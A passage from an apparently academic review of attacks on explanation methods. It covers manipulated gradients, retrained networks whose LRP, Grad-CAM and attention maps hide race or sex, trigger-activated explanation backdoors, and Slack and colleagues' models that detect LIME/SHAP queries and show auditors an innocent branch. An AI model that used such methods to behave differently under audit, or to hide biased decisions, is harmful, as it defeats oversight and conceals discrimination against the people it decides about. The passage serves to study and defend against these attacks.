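In the model S = q(w·x), the perturbation that changes the gradient most also changes the prediction most, so an attack on the explanation would be easy to notice. In the smoothed bank score, for an applicant with equal income and savings, the directions that change the gradient and the output fastest are at right angles. Raising income and savings together changes the output fastest and leaves the gradient unchanged, while raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount changes the gradient fastest and hardly affects the output.

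Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer whose units have perpendicular weight vectors. The direction that most changes the gradient is the weight vector of a single unit, while the direction that most changes the score is a weighted sum of all the weight vectors. They prove only that the two directions are not parallel, but if 100 units contribute equally to the sum, the angle between the sum and any one unit's weight vector is about 84 degrees. They also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and they describe the directions as orthogonal.

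An angle close to 90 degrees is not surprising in itself, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. An attacker can therefore keep the prediction while giving up very little freedom to change the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and for small changes, holding one output constant rules out only one of 3,072 independent directions.

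### Is the network or the method at fault?

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes two hypotheses about why attributions fail. The first is that the model is at fault, and the second is that the explanation method is. Ghorbani and colleagues defend the method by arguing that each map is correct at its own input, which fits the first hypothesis. The bank's score supports their argument, because Anna's result does respond to income and Ben's to savings. *ExSum* (2022) makes the same point with a decision tree that sends the values 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches, where it may use completely different features. A correct explanation has to differ between these two inputs, and one that stayed the same would hide the split.

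Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested whether a language model can keep its prediction while changing what it relies on. They built a two-part model so that they could tell which words it relied on without using attributions, whose reliability was in dispute. The first part selects about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and the second receives only those words and predicts whether the sentence is positive. They then replaced about 10% of the words with similar ones, looking for versions with the same prediction but a different selection.

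For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version whose selected words had nothing in common with the original selection, even when they counted synonyms as the same word. With 20% of the words replaced, the figure was 50.5%. An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that the model's reasoning is unchanged. But the percentages may overstate how often this happens in ordinary networks. The model selects only four words from a twenty-word sentence, and a model that must keep or drop each word may switch more abruptly than one that weighs them all.

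Training also affects fragility when the attribution method stays the same. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured how far an attack could move the normalised gradient, on a scale with a maximum of about 2. For ResNet-50 on a small set of photographs, the average fell from 0.61 to 0.10 when they trained with a higher learning rate (larger training steps), and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. The results varied widely between images, and the average for the transformer ViT-B/16 fell only from 0.11 to 0.07. Still, at least part of the fragility comes from the network and can be reduced by changing how it is trained.

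How much an attribution changes between Anna and Ben depends on the method as well as the network. If an absent feature counts as zero, Anna's Shapley values are 0.505 for income and 0.495 for savings. Ben's are the reverse, so the values barely change. Integrated gradients gave Anna 1.00 for income and 0 for savings, and these values flip completely for Ben. Both methods divide up the whole score of the same model, but Shapley values include what savings would have achieved without income, and integrated gradients along this path do not.

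Mehrpanah and colleagues found a similar split in transformers. Maps made from attention weights are easier to change when attention is concentrated, because the weights must add up to 1 and an attacker can shift concentrated weights further than evenly spread ones. Higher learning rates tend to concentrate attention, so the training that stabilized the gradient maps often failed to stabilize the attention maps and could make them less stable.

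Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to judge the attribution method separately from the network. They count two inputs as similar only if the inputs are close and the network gives the predicted class nearly the same raw score for both. For each image, they train a generator to produce such inputs and average the distance between the attributions. This is a fair correction to attacks that preserve only the label, but it does not remove the problem. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the whole output nearly constant and still changed the maps. Similarly, the function gives Anna and Ben exactly equal outputs but responds to different features for each. Kiourti and colleagues also set a wide tolerance for the raw score in their experiments, which makes the test less strict than its definition suggests.

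A third position is that current methods do not address well-defined problems and that nobody evaluates them against a specific criterion of correctness, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Freiesleben and König (2023) argue in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that a fooled method is not wrong, because it still describes the formal property it was built to describe. They conclude that explanations are very hard to interpret. The two positions are compatible for the gradient, which is well defined as a slope but becomes doubtful when read as a contribution.

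### Which uses of a map the defence saves

Ghorbani and colleagues' defence holds for an engineer who wants to know the slope at one exact input. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) consider a classifier that relies partly on background noise. They argue that a map for debugging may reasonably include the noisy pixels, but a map meant to help people understand the phenomenon itself should leave them out and may need to be more stable than the classifier.

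Even the engineer can rely on the gradient only for small changes. If Anna's income score fell by 0.10, her overall score would fall by only 0.01, because savings would then determine it. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.10.

The defence fails if a reader takes the map as the reason for the decision. Suppose the bank approves everyone above 0.95. Anna may read her slope of (1, 0), which is correct, as meaning that the bank approved her because of her income and that her savings were irrelevant. That conclusion is false even with no attacker involved, because without any income she would still have scored 0.99 and got the loan.

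An auditor usually wants to generalise from a few applicants to many, which requires the explanation to hold for similar people. If the bank replaced the savings score with a score based on sex, and Anna and Ben kept the same numbers, Anna's gradient for sex would correctly be zero, while Ben's would show sex as the only feature that mattered. An auditor who checked only Anna would not see that the model used sex.

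## Models trained to give false attributions

An attacker who changes inputs has to work on them one at a time, so an auditor who picks her own applicants will mostly see explanations that nobody has touched. Changing the model removes this limit. Model manipulation means training or altering a model so that its attributions mislead while its predictions on real data stay nearly the same. In the notation of Baniecki and Biecek, f becomes f′ in such a way that, for every input x in the data,

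$$g(f,x)\neq g(f',x),\qquad f(x)\approx f'(x)$$

The attack does not change the applicant's form, so nobody can expose it by comparing the form with an original. The attacker is usually the provider.

### Retraining a network to change its heatmaps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who finds that his income-prediction model is biased. Instead of removing the bias, he retrains the model so that the regulator's explanation tool no longer shows it. Heo and colleagues start from a finished network with weights w₀ and continue its training with a second goal:

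$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\mathcal{L}_C(w)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(w,w_0)$$

The first term is the usual classification error. The second measures how far the explanations are from what the developer wants, and λ sets the balance between the two. In a test on census income data, LRP at first gave high scores to race and sex. After retraining, neither feature appeared in the explanation, and the accuracy was essentially the same.

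Heo and colleagues' main experiments used three ImageNet networks and two kinds of fooling. Passive fooling makes the attribution map uninformative, for example by moving the high scores to the border of every picture. Active fooling makes the map wrong in a particular way. For this, they assembled pictures that contained both elephants and fire trucks, and trained the networks to swap the maps for the two classes, so that the explanation for "elephant" highlighted the truck.

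The table shows how often this worked when the regulator used the same tool that the retraining had targeted. The passive results come from 10,000 ordinary images and the active ones from 200 assembled pictures. The LRP maps are from a late layer of each network, where Heo and colleagues found manipulation easier than at the pixel level.

| Aim of the retraining | Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
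|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move scores to the border | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Lower the top-scoring pixels | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Move the centre of mass | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Swap the maps (elephant / fire truck) | LRP | 94.5% / 95.0% | 34.0% / 31.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
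| | Grad-CAM | 1.0% / 70.0% | 76.0% / 87.5% | 4.0% / 0.0% |

Passive fooling worked on most images in all but one case. Active fooling varied greatly in success between networks and failed almost completely on DenseNet121. This may be partly because the threshold was strict. A swap counted only if the new elephant map's rank correlation with the old truck map was at least 0.5 higher than with the old elephant map. A map spread over both objects fails this test but would still mislead a reader. Heo and colleagues saw some meaningful changes in DenseNet121's maps. They suspect that the network's complexity also matters, but three networks are too few to tell.

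Heo and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points for the top label and 1 point for the top five. The largest drop was in a ResNet50, from 76.1% to 73.0% for the top label and from 92.9% to 91.3% for the top five. A regulator who receives only the retrained network has no earlier figure to compare with, and 73% would not look suspicious.

Checking a second explanation method gives the regulator some protection, but it is hard to know how much. When Heo and colleagues targeted LRP to swap VGG19's maps, the Grad-CAM maps also swapped in 96.5% of images. When they targeted Grad-CAM instead, the LRP maps swapped in at most 1%. When they targeted LRP to move the scores to the image border, they fooled Grad-CAM on only 0.8% of images.

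A retrained network might have started to use the border of the picture, in which case its new map would be correct. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 they had retrained to lower the scores of Grad-CAM's top-scoring pixels. In each of 10,000 images, they altered pixels in order from the highest-scoring to the lowest on a given map, and measured how quickly the prediction got worse. The original network's map identified the pixels that mattered about equally well for both networks. The retrained network's map did worse than a random order, even on the retrained network itself. The original map was therefore still correct for this network, and the new map was false. The same test would be useful for the other retrained networks, especially those that lost more accuracy.

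The manipulation is also hard to undo. In the cases Heo and colleagues tried, adding random noise to the weights did not restore the original maps, and training a network to resist adversarial examples did not prevent the fooling. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, was harder to fool. Fooling it convincingly lowered top-five accuracy by about 10%, which a regulator might notice.

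### What the data leave open

These experiments show that retraining can change the maps, but they do not explain how two networks with the same predictions can have such different gradients. Anders and colleagues explain this with their theorem that such models exist. The theorem assumes that the data manifold has far fewer dimensions, d, than the input space, D. For the sheet of paper hanging in a room, d = 2 and D = 3.

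Any test of predictions on real data examines the model only on the sheet. Two models that agree everywhere on the sheet have the same training, validation and test error. They also have the same slopes along the sheet, because those slopes depend only on values there. The D − d slopes at right angles to the sheet depend on values off it, so no real application ever reveals them.

It remains to show that a smooth model with any chosen slopes in those directions exists. Near a flat part of the sheet, let x₁ to x_d give the position along it and x_{d+1} to x_D the distances from it. If f is the original model on the sheet, define

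$$F(x)=f(x_1,\dots,x_d)+\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}v_i\,x_i$$

All the distances are zero on the sheet, so F gives the same predictions as f there. But F's slope in each direction away from the sheet is v_i, which the provider can choose. For a curved sheet, Anders and colleagues build such functions on small patches and blend them smoothly.

A provider who wants a particular map can now set the free slopes to match it. Anders and colleagues scale both the gradient and the target map so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The error is then zero in the D − d free directions and at most 1 in each of the others, so

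$$\mathrm{MSE}\;\le\;\frac{d}{D}$$

The images of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Anders and colleagues set d to 30 for them because that was enough to reconstruct the images well, which makes the bound about 0.038. The proof covers the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and a simple version of LRP.

The bound is less impressive than it looks, because its entries refer to directions along and away from the sheet, while a reader sees pixels. Suppose that 784-pixel images differ only in overall brightness, so d = 1, and that the network's original gradient is the same positive number at every pixel. The provider wants the same map with its sign reversed. Any model that agrees with the original on the data must respond to brightness as before, so its pixel scores must add up to the same positive total. The closest the provider can get to the target is therefore the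 original map, the exact opposite of the target. Yet once the scores are scaled as the proof requires, the mean squared error is 1/784, exactly the bound.

How well a provider can copy a map therefore depends on how much of that map lies along the directions in which real data vary. If the map is a picture chosen without regard to the data, that part is usually small when d is much smaller than D, and the provider can make the rest as strong as it likes. The theorem's practical conclusion holds for most targets, though not for every target as the formula suggests.

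For deep networks, nobody can write down F directly, so Anders and colleagues approximated it by training. They used handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs, with a heatmap shaped like the number 42 as the target. The 42 also appeared in the heatmaps for unseen test images, with a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8. In the examples they display, a single network produced the false heatmap for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

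The predictions changed slightly, whereas in the theorem they stay identical. Anders and colleagues reported an accuracy change of about 0.2 percent. That fits the digits and clothing, where accuracy fell by at most 0.13 and 0.24 points, but on CIFAR-10 it fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. When they kept only the part of each map that lay along the estimated data surface, the maps from the original and manipulated networks looked similar again, which supports the theorem's account of where the manipulation happens.

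### A bank with a tax column

The credit model with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income shows the same mechanism in arithmetic that one can check by hand. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Anders and colleagues let the bank add a third feature, the tax paid, which is 0.4 times income for everybody. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − tax is then zero, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing a decision:

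$$(0.9,\;0.1,\;0)+1000\times(0,\;0.4,\;-1)=(0.9,\;400.1,\;-1000)$$

The weight on gender is still 0.9, but its share of all the weights, ignoring signs, has fallen from 90% to 0.06%. A reader sees this share in a bar chart or a ranking.

For example, a woman with a scaled income of 0.5 who has paid 0.2 in tax has an original score of −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85. Her new score is −0.9 + 200.05 − 200, which is also −0.85. Gradient times input now attributes 200.05 to her income, −200 to her tax and only −0.9 to her sex, so her sex appears to matter far less than the other two. Integrated gradients give the same three numbers if the baseline is zero. These add up exactly to her score, so completeness does not prevent the misleading explanation.

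An auditor who could read the weights would soon discover the manipulation. Statisticians recognize two enormous weights with opposite signs, on columns that always move together, as a warning sign that one column duplicates the other. If she replaces tax with 0.4 × income, she recovers the original weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank could make this less obvious by multiplying by 10 instead of 1,000, which gives weights of (0.9, 4.1, −10). Those look unremarkable, and gender still comes last with 6% of the total. In a deep network, the auditor would learn little from reading the weights, because there are millions of them and they have no separate meaning.

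She does not need the weights, though, if she can query the model. Changing only an applicant's sex from female to male raises the score by 1.8 in every version, which multiplies the odds of approval by about six. The manipulation does not change the effect of sex on decisions, so it misleads only people who rely on the attribution.

The bank's model also depends on tax being exactly 40% of income. If an allowance, for instance, makes an applicant's scaled tax differ from that by 0.001, the version with a multiplier of 1,000 shifts her score by one point, which is more than the weight on gender. Real tax rules would make that version's decisions erratic. A multiplier of 10 reduces the shift to 0.01 but hides gender less thoroughly. Anders and colleagues first tried their method on two real credit data sets, but the licences did not allow them to publish the results, so the published example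 uses generated applicants and a uniform tax rate.

### When the data fill most of the space

The theorem assumes that d is much smaller than D, which is plausible for photographs but less so for a short loan form. If real applicants vary independently in every direction, d equals D, and two smooth models that agree on all applicants have the same gradient. If applicants vary in 18 of 20 directions, the bound is 0.9, which is too weak to be useful.

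But a provider who only wants to hide one feature needs much less freedom than one who wants to copy an arbitrary picture. In the bank example, the applicants lie on a plane in three dimensions, so d/D is 2/3, and the bank still pushes gender to the bottom of the ranking. One free direction is enough to inflate the attributions of harmless-looking features. The provider also chooses the model's input columns, so it can increase D without increasing d by listing monthly income next to annual income, or a total next to its parts.

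Gradients can also fail to show that a model uses a feature with only two values. The bank codes gender as −1 or 1, so a flexible model's output could be constant near each of those values and jump somewhere between them, where there are no applicants. The gradient for gender would then be zero for every applicant, although switching gender would change the decision.

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) tried to train models to give false attributions. They took networks that predicted income, credit risk, bank marketing outcomes or reoffending, and trained them further with a penalty on the gradient for one sensitive feature, such as sex, race or age. The penalty applied only to this gradient, but the feature's scores also fell under five other attribution methods, including LIME and an approximation of SHAP. In the income data, the number of people for whom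 SHAP ranked sex among the top five features fell from about 3,800 to almost none. With LIME, it fell from about 4,000 to 29.

The retraining also lowered average test accuracy by 2.2 to 5.8 points, depending on the data and the feature, and changed the predictions for between 7% and 19% of people. Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME and SHAP largely avoids these side effects by treating real and artificial inputs differently.

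Dimanov and colleagues argue that their retrained models still used the hidden feature, because these models were more accurate than models for which that feature was held constant. However, the retraining had no consistent effect on six measures of fairness, and some models became fairer. A lower attribution score may therefore partly reflect a real reduction in the feature's influence. The experiments give stronger support to the claim that a low score is poor evidence of fairness than to the claim that the retraining merely concealed the original unfairness.

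### Attention weights in text models

People often treat a text model's attention weights on words as an attribution. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models with a penalty that grew with the attention on a list of forbidden words. In one task, the models classified short biographies as describing either surgeons or other physicians. The researchers selected the biographies so that most surgeons were men and most other physicians were women, and put words such as "she" and "Mr" on the list.

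In a BiLSTM, a network that reads text in both directions, attention to the gender words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. BERT, an early transformer, computes attention in parallel units called heads. The largest share of attention that any head gave to those words fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, while accuracy went from 97.2% to 97.1%.

These figures alone do not prove that gender mattered much, because the models were 93% to 95% accurate without gender words. Pruthi and colleagues got better evidence from another task, in which they labelled biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns. The BiLSTM was 63.3% accurate without the pronouns and 100% accurate with them, even after the penalty had reduced its attention to the pronouns to almost zero.

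The information reached the output by other routes. A BiLSTM mixes each word's representation with those of its neighbours before it applies attention, so the representation of the word next to "she" can encode the gender. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, over 99% of the predictions were still correct. A simpler model without this mixing learned longer vectors for the forbidden words. A weight of 0.01 on a vector a hundred times as long contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the original vector, so the weight by itself does not measure the contribution.

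The penalty did not always work so well. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive and every word of the review was forbidden, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. BERT's accuracy stayed above 90%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lacked the capacity to meet both goals.

Three graduate students then judged from highlighted biographies whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention weights, and for none when they saw the manipulated ones, although both models relied on gender. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured the model's reasons on a scale from 1 to 4. The original highlights scored 3.00 and the manipulated ones 2.67. The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly with one another.

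### Explanations that turn false on a signal

A provider or contractor can also build in a backdoor, so that the attributions are normal during an audit and turn false only when the input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, extend backdoors from predictions to explanations and distinguish three aims:

- The trigger changes only the explanation, for example to a fixed pattern, and the prediction stays the same.
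- In a red-herring attack, the trigger changes the prediction as well, and the explanation points to something harmless.
- In full disguise, the trigger changes the prediction, but the explanation stays as it would have been in the clean model.

Noppel and colleagues report that such attacks work on gradients, on class activation maps (the family that includes Grad-CAM) and on methods that pass scores back through the network. The attacker's best aim depends on the setting. For an Android malware detector, they used a red herring, which made the detector classify a malicious app as benign and highlight its benign features. Full disguise would make no sense there, because the explanation would list the malicious features beside a verdict that the app is safe. With images, full disguise can defeat defences that inspect explanations for backdoors.

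An auditor who does not know the trigger could find it only by luck, since training keeps the predictions and explanations normal on all other inputs. Baniecki and Biecek also describe a reverse design by Viering and colleagues, in which the network gives manipulated Grad-CAM maps by default and returns the original ones when the trigger is present. A provider could then give true explanations to its own engineers and false ones to everyone else.

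Language models can also explain their answers in words, which are not attributions but may serve the same purpose for a reader. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) compared the explanations that backdoored models wrote for clean and triggered inputs. For film reviews with a one-word trigger, the average relevance rating fell from 4.48 on clean inputs to 2.01 on triggered ones, and the average clarity rating fell from 4.07 to 2.16. Poor explanations might therefore help expose a backdoor built only to change the answer. Noppel and colleagues' attacks on image models and malware detectors remove that kind of clue by training the explanation along with the prediction.

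## Hiding a biased feature from LIME and SHAP

Noppel and colleagues' backdoors stay inactive until someone adds a trigger to the input. A provider can deceive LIME or SHAP without adding a trigger, because both methods query the model on artificial inputs, which a classifier can learn to distinguish from real records. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate when given real people's records but not when given inputs that look artificial. An auditor who uses LIME or SHAP therefore sees mostly the non-discriminatory behaviour.

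The deployed model e has two branches, where f is the biased model and ψ is an innocent one:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ comes from the real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The innocent branch bases its output on a harmless feature, the decoy, which then appears in the attribution where race or sex should be. The provider has only a sample of real records, so it cannot perfectly separate real inputs from artificial ones. It uses a third model, the detector, to predict whether an input is real, and the detector's accuracy limits how well the deception works. Like the example of the bank's tax column, this construction exploits the freedom to choose a model's outputs off the data manifold, but here f can be any model and doesn't need retraining.

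### How much of race's Shapley value remains

Suppose a bank records race and n other yes-or-no features, all coded 0 or 1. In every real application, the n other features are either all 0 or all 1, and both races occur with either pattern. The bank's model outputs 1 for a refusal. When the n features all have the same value, the model outputs the value of race, so every real decision depends on race alone. When their values differ, which happens only in artificial mixtures, it outputs the value of the first of them, the decoy.

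Suppose an applicant's features are all 1, and those of a single background record are all 0. To find race's Shapley value, we add race to every possible group S of the other features and record how the output changes. Features outside the group take the background value of 0.

- If S is empty, the other features are all 0 and agree, so adding race changes the output from 0 to 1.
- If S contains all n features, they are all 1 and agree, so adding race again changes the output from 0 to 1.
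- If S contains some of the features but not all, they disagree. The model follows the decoy, and adding race changes nothing.

Only the first two groups count. With n + 1 features in total, the Shapley formula gives each of them the same weight:

$$\phi_{\text{race}}=\frac{0!\,n!}{(n+1)!}+\frac{n!\,0!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{2}{n+1}$$

If the model used race on every input, race would score 1 and the other features 0. The innocent branch reduces race's score to 2/3 when n = 2 and to 0.2 when n = 9.

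The same calculation gives the decoy a score of (n − 1)(n + 2)/(n(n + 1)) and each remaining feature −2/(n(n + 1)). For n = 2, race and the decoy tie at 2/3 and the third feature gets −1/3. For n = 9, the decoy gets 0.98, race 0.2 and each of the other eight features about −0.02. Race's score is n times the size of each remaining feature's score, so race never falls below second place, and an applicant who receives her top three reasons would still see it.

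The two comparisons that keep race visible change only race. One of them compares the applicant with someone identical except for race, who could be a real applicant. A model that discriminates between real applicants has to discriminate in that comparison too, so it cannot use its unbiased branch there.

### Why LIME is easier to deceive

In Slack and colleagues' experiments, LIME made its copies by adding random noise to every feature, so a yes-or-no feature could come out at 0.4, a value no real record contains. The innocent branch can then answer nearly all the queries, and race's coefficient can fall to zero. SHAP's copies combine the person's own values with background values, so each value may look ordinary and only the combination is odd. When Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) repeated the attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, their detectors were 99% accurate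 at telling LIME's copies from real records but only 71% to 85% accurate for SHAP's. These figures give copies and real records equal weight.

SHAP also gives the greatest weight to the mixtures that are hardest to recognise. The version under attack fits a weighted linear model to the model's outputs, as LIME does, but takes its weights from the Shapley formula. With ten features, a mixture that takes one or nine values from the person gets 70 times the weight of one that takes five. A mixture with nine differs from a real record in only one value.

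Slack and colleagues give local accuracy, SHAP's counterpart to the completeness of integrated gradients, as a further reason. It tends to spread the scores over several features. The effect is clearest for a Black defendant whom the model classes as high risk because of his race, but whose decoy feature has the value that stands for low risk. The decoy's score then points toward low risk, so other features, which may include race, have to make up the total. LIME has no such rule, and its linear model may even predict low risk for this man.

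### Results on three data sets

Slack and colleagues tested extreme versions of f that used only the protected feature. On the COMPAS data, f predicted high risk for every African American defendant and low risk for everyone else. On Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 US communities, it predicted violent crime from the white share of the population. On German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants, it used gender. The decoys for the first two datasets were invented columns uncorrelated with the protected feature. For German Credit, the decoy was a real feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

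When f ran without the innocent branch, both methods ranked the protected feature as the most important. The table shows results for the tenth of each data set held out for testing. With two decoys, the innocent branch based its decision on whether their values differed.

| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME ranks the decoy first (one decoy) | 100% | 100% | 91% |
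| SHAP does not rank the protected feature first (one decoy) | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP does not rank the protected feature first (two decoys) | 67% | 71% | not tested |
| Decisions that match f, model built against LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Decisions that match f, model built against SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The attack hid the bias from LIME almost completely. With one decoy, the protected feature ranked second or third only about as often as any other feature. With two, the decoys ranked first and second for nearly everyone. In one COMPAS explanation, the attack changed the coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0.0 and the decoy's from 0.0 to 0.42.

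The SHAP figures reflect a weaker form of success, because they count the cases in which the protected feature lost first place. It may often have come second, as race does in the bank example. In the SHAP explanation that Slack and colleagues print, race has a much smaller score but still appears. The attack was less successful with two decoys, which they attribute to local accuracy. Race also needs a smaller score to come first when two decoys share the credit. In their introduction, they nevertheless claim that neither method flagged the protected feature as important for any test case. Their results contradict this for SHAP, since race stayed in first place for 16% of the COMPAS defendants with one decoy and 33% with two.

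German Credit is the most realistic of the three tests because its decoy is a reason a bank might really give. It is also the smallest, with only about 100 people in the held-back tenth, so the 85% has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. On the other two data sets, the main reason shown for a decision was a meaningless column, which an auditor would probably have asked about.

### How well the detector has to work

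Slack and colleagues also trained many detectors of different quality on COMPAS. They rated each by its F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of artificial inputs the detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct. With a poor detector, both methods still ranked race first. SHAP's explanations began to change at a score of about 0.45 and changed gradually, and hiding race from SHAP completely took a very accurate detector. LIME's explanations began to change at a higher score but did so abruptly, and LIME was very vulnerable above 0.8.

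LIME's change may look abrupt partly because it is measured in ranks. If a detector catches a share p of the copies and misses a random selection of them, race keeps about 1 − p of its original coefficient and the decoy gets about p. The coefficients change smoothly with p, but the two features swap ranks when p passes one half.

Changing the auditor's settings did little to prevent the attacks. The attack on LIME worked equally well when the neighbourhood was much narrower or somewhat wider than the default, and when distance was measured differently. The models built to fool SHAP were designed for a background of ten averaged records, but the attack worked just as well with five or fifteen, and better with a background of all zeros.

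The choice of method mattered more. Models built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, while models built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A provider therefore has to know or guess which tool the auditor will use, which isn't difficult if a regulator publishes its procedure. A provider that is unsure would do better to build its model to deceive SHAP.

### What the hiding cost

Deceiving SHAP changed some of the real decisions. When the detector misclassifies a real person as an artificial input, the innocent branch makes the decision. A decoy that is 0 or 1 with equal chance matches f about half the time. The model for Communities and Crime differed from f on a quarter of the communities, so the innocent branch probably decided about half of all communities. The same estimate for COMPAS is 18% of defendants. In these cases the decision did depend on the decoy, so attributing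 it to the decoy was correct.

The models were also so biased that an outcome test would expose either one immediately, without any attribution. The COMPAS version of f classifies all African American defendants as high risk and nobody else. Even in the model built to fool SHAP, which changes 9% of these decisions, the gap between the groups would be at least about 81 percentage points, assuming that the test group had the same racial make-up as the whole data set and that every change narrowed the gap as much as possible. For German Credit, the corresponding minimum gap between men and women is about 35 points.

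A provider hiding bias would more likely have a model that uses race as one factor among many and produces a racial gap that the provider can blame on income or criminal record. Slack and colleagues did not test such a model. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) came closer to this case in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Much as Dimanov and colleagues did, they trained a neural network to predict income from census data, then trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The second network, which had no detector or separate branches, made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of people, but its average SHAP value for sex was zero.

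Other descriptions of the result tend to omit these qualifications. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, reports that both methods could be comprehensively deceived with minimal loss of predictive accuracy. That is accurate for LIME but not for SHAP, which still ranked race first for up to a third of the defendants. The survey also lists income prediction among the experiments, but none of them tested it.

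### Later repeats of the experiment

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment before testing a combination of LIME and SHAP. They describe the results of the repeat as "near identical" to the original. The attack's success rose sharply against LIME once the detector's F1 score passed 0.75, and gradually against SHAP from about 0.5. They used mostly the original code, so the repeat shows that the published numbers are reproducible but doesn't test the attack on new data or with new models.

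The repeats on all three data sets suggest that a model can deceive SHAP while matching f more often than it first appeared. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, the models built against SHAP matched f on 91% to 93% of COMPAS defendants, 83% of German Credit applicants and 97% to 99% of communities. The original figure for communities was 75%. It is less clear how thoroughly their models deceived SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer scored each explanation by how well its ranking matched the features that the model really used. For Communities and Crime, the SHAP score was 0.08 without the attack and 0.07 with it. Because the score was so low even without the attack, it can't show much about how well the attack worked.

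In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) built ten deceptive models on the three data sets and tested which features the models relied on for real records. They predicted the model's decision on each record from its decisions on the records with the most similar value of a single feature. The protected feature alone predicted 95.5% to 100% of decisions correctly, and the decoys 68% to 76.5%. For the two models built to fool SHAP on Communities and Crime, the protected feature predicted 98.5% and 95.5% correctly. The innocent branch therefore can't have decided half of those communities, although it probably did in the original experiment.

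*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures and adds an argument but no new evidence. It treats the biased model and its deceptive version as members of a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions. It argues that two models' explanations should differ if the models reach their decisions about real people in different ways, but that their explanations for real people should be the same if the models differ only on inputs that no real person could have. By this standard, SHAP's explanation of the deceptive model is wrong.

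### Was SHAP wrong?

SHAP made no arithmetical mistake in the bank example. The score of 0.2 for race is the correct Shapley value of the function that the bank deployed, and that function really does follow the decoy on most mixtures. Whether the score is also a correct explanation depends on how one removes a feature from a model that cannot run without it. The two main proposals for the value of a group S are

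$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The first, called interventional, fills in the missing features with background values, whether or not they fit the known values. The SHAP software computes this version in practice. The second, called conditional, fills them in only with values that occur together with the known values in real data.

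Conditional values reveal the model's use of race in the bank example. Suppose that race is independent of the other features and that half of all real applicants belong to each race. The expected output is then 0.5 when race is unknown, whichever other features are known, and 1 when race is known. Race therefore gets 0.5, the whole difference between the average output and this applicant's refusal, and every other feature gets zero. The calculation never uses mixtures, so the model's behaviour on them has no effect. Conditional values also gave similar explanations for the two networks in the census experiment.

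Frye and colleagues argue that interventional values can mislead even without deliberate manipulation. They generated records with 20 features and trained a model to detect outliers, which were records whose first five features broke a pattern that all the others followed. The model was 100% accurate, so those five features were known to be the right explanation. Yet one of the other 15 features ranked in the top five in about a quarter of the interventional explanations at the lowest noise level, and in two thirds at the highest. Mixing real records had created artificial outliers, and the scores partly reflected the model's output on those. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises the same objection about a model with a feature that is the product of two others. In almost every mixture, that feature no longer equals the product, so the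 model has to make predictions for kinds of records it was not trained on.

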